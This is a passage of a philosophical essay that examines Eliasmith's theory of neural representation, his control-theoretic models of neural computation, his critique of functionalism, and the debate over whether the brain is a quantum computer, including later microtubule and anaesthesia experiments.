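The same ratio causes trouble once there are more than two candidates. Suppose a third of cats are ginger and the response occurs for 97% of them. Ginger cats then score 1.61, higher than the 1.49 for cats in general, so the firing should be about ginger cats. Toy cats that trigger the response 95% of the time would score 1.58, also higher than cats in general, though they aren't cats. The ratio is always highest for whichever narrow class triggers the response most reliably. Eliasmith avoids this by assuming that the bird divides its world into cats and non-cats, but a theory of content should explain that division. He also excludes candidates defined partly by viewing conditions, such as "this cat at dusk", but this doesn't exclude ginger cats, because being ginger is a property of the cat.

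He cites a second measure, average mutual information. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio for each of the four combinations (cat or non-cat, firing or silence) and averages these logarithms, weighted by how often each combination occurs. For the bird, this is about 0.0032 bits. The distinction between ginger cats and everything else scores only 0.0018 bits, so the narrower category no longer scores higher. But because the average covers both cats and non-cats, it is the same whether one asks how far the firing depends on a cat's presence or on its absence. Average mutual information can therefore identify the distinction the neurons are sensitive to, but not which side of it the firing is about.

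One could use the average to choose a distinction, then the ratio to choose a side of it. Eliasmith doesn't set out such a procedure, and he treats statistical dependence and mutual information as interchangeable. The procedure wouldn't solve the disjunction problem anyway. If one encounter in a thousand is with a toy cat, the distinction between cats-or-toys and everything else has an average of about 0.0037 bits, which is higher than the average for the distinction between cats and everything else.

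Eliasmith would accept some of these disjunctions. He distinguishes errors by a person's own standard from errors by the standard of a community or of the facts. Someone who can't tell cats from dogs, and calls them all dogs, makes no error by her own standard when she calls a cat a dog, though the people around her can correct her. A bird that can't tell toys from cats is in the same position. This view is consistent, but it allows personal error only when the individual has a separate response for the thing mistaken. Blouw has a stricter requirement, that something other than an individual's own sorting of things must fix what a concept refers to, or nobody could misclassify a vegetable as a fruit. Eliasmith's personal standard doesn't clearly meet this requirement, since it comes from the individual's own responses, taken over all conditions.

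### Dogs, photons and the edge of the nervous system

Eliasmith argues that a neuron's "dog" response is about the dog, even though light reaches the eye before the neuron responds. The response doesn't depend on any particular photons, since these vanish when the eye absorbs them and the firing continues. A critic could propose that the response is about all the photons that ever bounce off the dog and reach the eye. Eliasmith replies that the dog is what those photons have in common, so it is simpler to name the dog. Dogs also bark and smell, and the brain goes on to treat the thing represented as vicious or friendly, though photons are neither.

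These are sensible reasons to choose the dog, but dependence isn't one of them. By a basic theorem of information theory, a response can't carry more average mutual information about a remote cause than about the nearer events through which that cause acts. If the dog affects the brain only through the senses, the response carries at most as much information about the dog as about the complete pattern of light, sound and smell. Simplicity and use therefore have to decide between them. Simplicity is a strong reason to choose the object in the case of neurons deep in the visual system, some of which respond to an object from any angle, because a list of all the patterns of light that set them off would be enormous. For the light receptors themselves, Eliasmith readily accepts that the referent is photons.

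The condition about computational descriptions seems to give the theorist more freedom. Eliasmith writes that groups of neurons, considered as vehicles, are "in some sense, up to us", and a theorist can describe almost anything as a computation. For example, he says that the eye and its muscles decode a represented eye position into an actual one. If that counts as a computational description, the actual position can't be the referent, although he says it is.

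In 2005 Eliasmith tightened the rule by applying it only outside the nervous system and limiting the computational description to neurons. This removes most of the freedom, because anatomists can say where the nervous system ends. A small drawback is that the later rule, taken literally, excludes a case the dissertation allowed, in which a person watching a live scan of her own brain has a thought about one of the neural states on the screen.

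The phrase "all stimulus conditions" is also open to interpretation. Some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving spots. In a pond where nearly every such spot is an insect, their firing depends about equally on spots and on insects. If the conditions also include a laboratory where experimenters dangle pellets, the firing depends more on spots. Whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it therefore depends on how much weight the laboratory gets. Eliasmith suggests counting any change in the physical variables that relate an object to the animal, such as distance or lighting, as a change of conditions. Otherwise he would leave the definition to the sciences that already use the term, and he concedes that this can look like "passing the buck".

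## Is the brain a computer, and of what kind?

Eliasmith's theory of content relies on the computations that neurons perform, which take time. His 2003 paper *Moving Beyond Metaphors* uses modern control theory to account for that time. Two of the paper's principles cover encoding, decoding and transformation. Under a third, neural representations are the state variables of a control system, whose equations describe how the represented quantity changes over time.

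### A memory for position

His example is LIP, an area of the parietal cortex in mammals. In the relevant experiments an animal briefly sees a target and has to wait for a signal before it responds. Neurons in LIP keep firing during the wait, so they seem to remember where the target was. If x is the position in degrees from the midline and u is the input, an ideal memory obeys

dx/dt = u

This is the basic equation of modern control theory, with A set to 0 and B to 1. Neurons don't naturally hold a value when the input stops, because the current that a spike produces in the next neuron soon dies away. The synaptic time constant τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Suppose the population feeds its output back to itself with strength A′ and receives outside input with strength B′. In a simple model of the synapse,

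τ dx/dt = −x + A′x + B′u

The term −x represents the fading. If A′ is 1, the feedback cancels this term exactly, and if B′ also equals τ, the equation reduces to the ideal memory. Eliasmith explains in *Neurocomputational models* that modellers can translate any standard control system into neural form in this way.

An input of 20 degrees per second for half a second moves x to 10 degrees, and perfect feedback holds it there. If τ is 0.1 seconds, x would fall to 3.7 degrees within 0.1 seconds without feedback. With feedback of 0.99, the time constant is 10 seconds, so x falls to about 3.7 degrees after 10 seconds. With feedback of 1.01, x grows to about 27 degrees in the same time. A useful memory therefore needs very accurate feedback from noisy neurons. The feedback also can't be perfect everywhere, since the decoded estimate of x will be slightly too high at some positions and too low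 at others. The memory then drifts until it reaches a position where the estimate matches x, so errors should cluster around certain positions, which experimenters could check.

Eliasmith and his colleague Conklin used the same principle to model how a rat, after wandering in search of a target, runs straight back to its starting point using only its sense of its own movement. In the model, 4,000 spiking neurons hold the rat's estimated location as a bump of activity, and velocity signals move the bump. After a circular path, the estimate had drifted by 11%. The best earlier model used 300,000 neurons and had an error of about 100%. The new model also contradicts earlier models by predicting that the rat can find its way back with its head turned away from its direction of travel. That prediction is the better test, since a model can reproduce a rat's behavior without working the way the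 rat's brain does.

### Verdicts on symbolicism and connectionism

Besides faulting symbolicist models for neglecting time, Eliasmith calls them brittle, because a little damage can ruin them, and finds them unconvincing about the early stages of perception. But he wants to keep their representations and capabilities. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that thought depends on structure, as in the difference between "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Eliasmith replies that lists of numbers can represent structure too. He cites work by Tony Plate in which one mathematical operation combines a list for a role, such as the chaser, with a list for the dog, and another approximately recovers the list for the dog.

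Connectionism is much closer to Eliasmith's view, and he asked whether his theory was only a glorified version of it. He answered that connectionists had no principled way to build a high-level hypothesis into a network. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard, for example, had proposed that the visual system works like a Kalman filter, a procedure that combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to the more reliable of the two. Using the third principle, a modeller can start from the filter's equations and calculate the connections that implement them. Eliasmith didn't see how anyone could train a network to do this, and he added that connecting ten billion nodes and training them "will probably not result in much".

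That prediction was wrong. Engineers have since trained networks with hundreds of billions of connections, and these can write software and prove theorems. The narrower claim has also weakened. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter is the procedure with the smallest average squared error. So if a modeller trains a network with feedback connections to minimise that error, and the training succeeds, the network will behave very much like a Kalman filter. But the modeller can't tell from its behaviour how its connections produce the result, and finding out can take a great deal of work. With Eliasmith's method, the modeller knows from the start what the connections are for. He also offers it as a way to analyse connections that a network has learned. His criticism is still a good one if the aim is to understand a brain.

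He also says his theory is preferable if he is right about at least one strength and one weakness of each rival. This doesn't follow, because his theory might have worse weaknesses. He admits that in 2003 its successes were few and relatively simple.

### Turing machines and timing

Functionalists often support multiple realisability with an argument from Turing machines. They argue that minds are computational systems, that Turing machines completely describe any computational system, and that these descriptions don't mention materials, so one can define a mind without mentioning materials. In his 2002 paper, Eliasmith objects that this argument uses "computational system" in two senses. A mind is a computational system in the sense of a physical thing that computes, but a Turing machine completely describes only a set of computations, leaving out the speed and mass of whatever performs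 them.

A functionalist can reply that those omissions don't matter to the mind. Eliasmith answers with the example of two machines that compute the same function, deciding whether something is a friend or a foe, one in less than a second and the other in nearly ten minutes. They are equivalent as Turing machines, but a foe could destroy the slow one before it finished.

Eliasmith's appeal to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov is less successful. One computer can run another's programs by using an emulator, a program that imitates the other machine. Eliasmith takes Kolmogorov to have proved that the emulator's extra steps make two implementations significantly different unless they are almost identical. But Kolmogorov's theorem is about the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, not the number of steps a program takes. Emulators do usually slow a computer down, but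 the friend-or-foe example shows this without the theorem.

Eliasmith also argues that Turing machine descriptions are too easy to find. Suppose engineers build a four-state adding machine in silicon, then build the same machine with water pipes. A scientist who didn't know what the devices were for could describe each in countless ways and might never find the four states. She might also find a description that matched one of them to a device running a randomly chosen program. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer the brain's program from its physics. A functionalist can reduce the problem by requiring that a description also predict how a device would respond to new inputs, since most accidental matches would fail that test.

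By 2003 Eliasmith was proposing to reform functionalism with "temporal functionalism", which identifies a mental state by its inputs, its outputs and their time course. The view rests on a distinction between computing in time and computing over time. A machine computes in time when it reaches its answer within a certain period. Two plus three is five however long the sum takes, so any deadline is a requirement added to the function. A machine computes over time when time is a variable in the function itself, as it is for the position memory. Given an input of 20 degrees per second, the memory should output 5 degrees after a quarter of a second and 10 degrees after half a second.

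A functionalist can add these times to the description. Silicon chips with the same timing as a person's neurons would then have the same mental states, so multiple realisability would still hold, but for a smaller range of systems. Eliasmith seems to accept this, because he suggests specifying the range of timings within which a system counts as being in a given state.

It is harder to say whether the times should be in seconds, because Eliasmith's argument shows that timing matters but not that absolute speed does. If the woman who remembers the cup were slowed tenfold, along with everything around her, she would still find it, since success depends only on her timing relative to her surroundings. Eliasmith mentions shooting pains and relaxed conversations as states whose character depends on their dynamics, but their relative timing would also stay the same in the slowed world.

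### Literal and metaphorical computers

In *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, Eliasmith (2010) grants that some Turing machine describes what the brain does and that, because neurons are noisy, even a finite-state machine would be enough. He thinks this is uninteresting and asks whether the best mathematical description is computational, dynamical, statistical or control-theoretic. He wants one that connects simply with measurements, divides the brain into useful parts and allows for variability.

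Control theory does best by these criteria. The standard models of single neurons are electrical circuits, with quantities such as membrane resistance that physiologists can measure. A table of discrete states could reproduce a neuron's behaviour but would be much more complicated. Digital computers usually separate memory from processor, a division the cortex doesn't have. Control theorists instead divide a system into a controller and the "plant" it controls, which suits the motor system and the body. Statistical models, such as Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli's model of how people misjudge speed at low contrast, can predict well but don't identify the mechanism.

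Eliasmith accepts that a good description can be defined in other ways. His criteria favour theories that stay close to neurons, but someone studying long division might learn more from the order of the steps. Turing's view of the brain was close to Eliasmith's. According to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022), Turing wrote in 1948 that brains are probably "continuous controlling machines", and in 1950 that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine.

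Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, argues that it is hard to call the brain a computer in a way that is both literal and informative. If a computer is any physical device that can in principle compute every computable function, the brain is one, but this explains little about thinking. If a computer is hardware running software, or a machine with a processor and separate memory, the comparison explains more but is a metaphor. Finley counts "encoding" among these metaphors, but Eliasmith defines encoding and decoding by equations. Those equations already allow for neural codes being only approximate, which Finley considers a difference from digital codes. Eliasmith's theory is therefore a good candidate for a description that is both literal and informative.

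Eliasmith adds that his models produce spikes that can be compared with recorded spikes, whereas nobody knows how to measure a data structure in a brain. He admits that the decoders can't be measured either, and justifies them by the success of the models' predictions. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta uses the term "literal interpretation" for inferring from a model's success that the brain really performs the model's computations. The inference is risky here because, when a population of neurons represents several variables, different choices of variables can lead to exactly the same connections.

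Evidence cited by Finley gives some support to Eliasmith's claim that the computer metaphor kept cognitive scientists away from control theory. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people the same crime statistics but described crime to some as a beast and to others as a virus. The first group was more likely to favour catching and jailing criminals, and the second to favour improving education and reducing poverty. Finley concedes that there has been very little work on whether computer metaphors influence theorists similarly.

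### The quantum computer

The quantum computer has become another model for the mind. Hameroff (1998), an anaesthetist, recalled that people had once compared memory to a seal ring in wax and the mind to a telegraph circuit. He suggested that if quantum computers were built, "consciousness may inevitably be seen as some form of quantum computation".

An ordinary computer stores bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both, called a superposition. For some problems, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, this allows much faster methods than any known for ordinary computers. But contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence.

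Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose propose that quantum superpositions form in microtubules, thin protein tubes inside cells, and that each one collapses on its own at a threshold set by gravity. They identify these collapses with moments of consciousness. The time to collapse is t = ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the superposition, so larger superpositions collapse sooner. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), Hameroff and Penrose first set t at 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, which required about 20 billion tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules. They later considered a t of 10⁻⁷ seconds. A superposition that brief is easier to sustain but requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

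Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, accept that quantum physics underlies everything in the brain. But they think one can explain thought in terms of neurons without mentioning quantum physics, just as one can explain a bird's flight by the shape and stiffness of its wings without mentioning the atomic bonds that hold its feathers together.

Their computational argument is about timescales. Timing spikes to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information they carry, and even the barn owl's precise hearing works in microseconds. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a neuron and 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. Excitations in even the shortest microtubules take about 10⁻⁷ seconds, a million times longer than a superposition would last there. This is strong evidence against a superposition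 that has to last while a neuron fires, but weaker evidence against brief events with lasting effects. Litt and colleagues recognise this and rely on biological arguments against such events.

Most quantum computers need extreme cold and isolation, whereas brains are warm and wet. Quantum computers also need elaborate error correction, because nobody can copy an unknown qubit or check it directly without disturbing it. Litt and colleagues doubt that evolution would have produced such a system, and they see no need for it, since nothing suggests that brains can factor large numbers quickly. A method that is faster on large problems can also be slower on small ones. For example, one that takes 9000 × n⁷ steps is slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps until n reaches 54. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the example shows only that a quantum method need not help. Litt and colleagues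 also ask whether carrots are conscious too, since microtubules occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms.

Litt and colleagues argue on psychological grounds that nothing about the mind requires a quantum explanation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Penrose argued that mathematicians can see these truths and therefore do something no computer can. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see them only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know this about whatever system describes their own reasoning. Hameroff argued that anaesthetics work by disrupting quantum states in proteins. Litt and colleagues answer that anaesthetics act on ion channels, which control the flow of charged particles into and out of neurons.

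Hameroff replied in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer* (2007) that the two accounts are compatible. He placed the quantum events in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input, while the neuron adds up that input before firing. He also doubted that neurocomputation alone could explain synchronised gamma rhythms, which he linked to consciousness. Both accounts could be true, but an unexplained rhythm isn't evidence of qubits. In 2002, he and two colleagues had answered Tegmark by calculating that superpositions in the proteins of microtubules could last longer than Tegmark had estimated. Litt and colleagues said in a note that this made an implausible mechanism even more complicated, which is a fair complaint but doesn't rebut the calculation.

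### Microtubules and anaesthesia since 2006

Later experiments have made microtubules more interesting. When light excites the amino acid tryptophan in isolated microtubules, the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shorten this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Ma and Wang think quantum coherence explains the energy's movement better than classical hopping. They also describe experiments in which large groups of tryptophans emitted ultraviolet light cooperatively. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* only predicts that anaesthetics would disrupt this emission.

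In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats then took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane, and seven of the eight showed the effect. But every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness in their late sessions than in their early ones, though over a longer period. The researchers estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 seconds of the delay. When they left out eight outlying measurements, however, the 95% confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain most or all of it. A separate group on the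 same schedule without the drug would have been a better control.

A later study in mice strengthens the case. Ma and Wang say it broadly replicated the result with other drugs that act on microtubules, and *Conscious active inference II* calls it a dramatic confirmation. The evidence from people is slight. Surgical patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy needed more opioid painkillers, but Khan and colleagues note that the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly.

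Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, takes such findings as support for the Penrose-Hameroff theory. Supporters also argue, in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, that decades of work on receptors and ion channels have not fully explained anaesthesia. That is a reason to study microtubules and weakens one of Litt and colleagues' arguments. But microtubules also transport materials within neurons, so a drug that acts on them could change how an animal responds to anaesthesia without affecting any quantum state.

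Quantum effects occur in cells, for example in the capture of light in photosynthesis and when energy moves coherently through a protein for about 10⁻⁸ seconds. But to show that a brain is a quantum computer, researchers would have to find superpositions in living neurons that store information, interact in a controlled way and affect what the neurons do. Ma and Wang report experiments in which changing the vibrations of microtubules altered the firing of cultured neurons, but they say that other laboratories still need to establish whether such effects are stable and meet the theory's quantum conditions in an intact brain. Eliasmith remarked in 2010 that nobody had offered a quantum explanation of even a simple cognitive task, and the microtubule experiments don't provide one. The feedback model does explain how neurons could remember a position for ten seconds.
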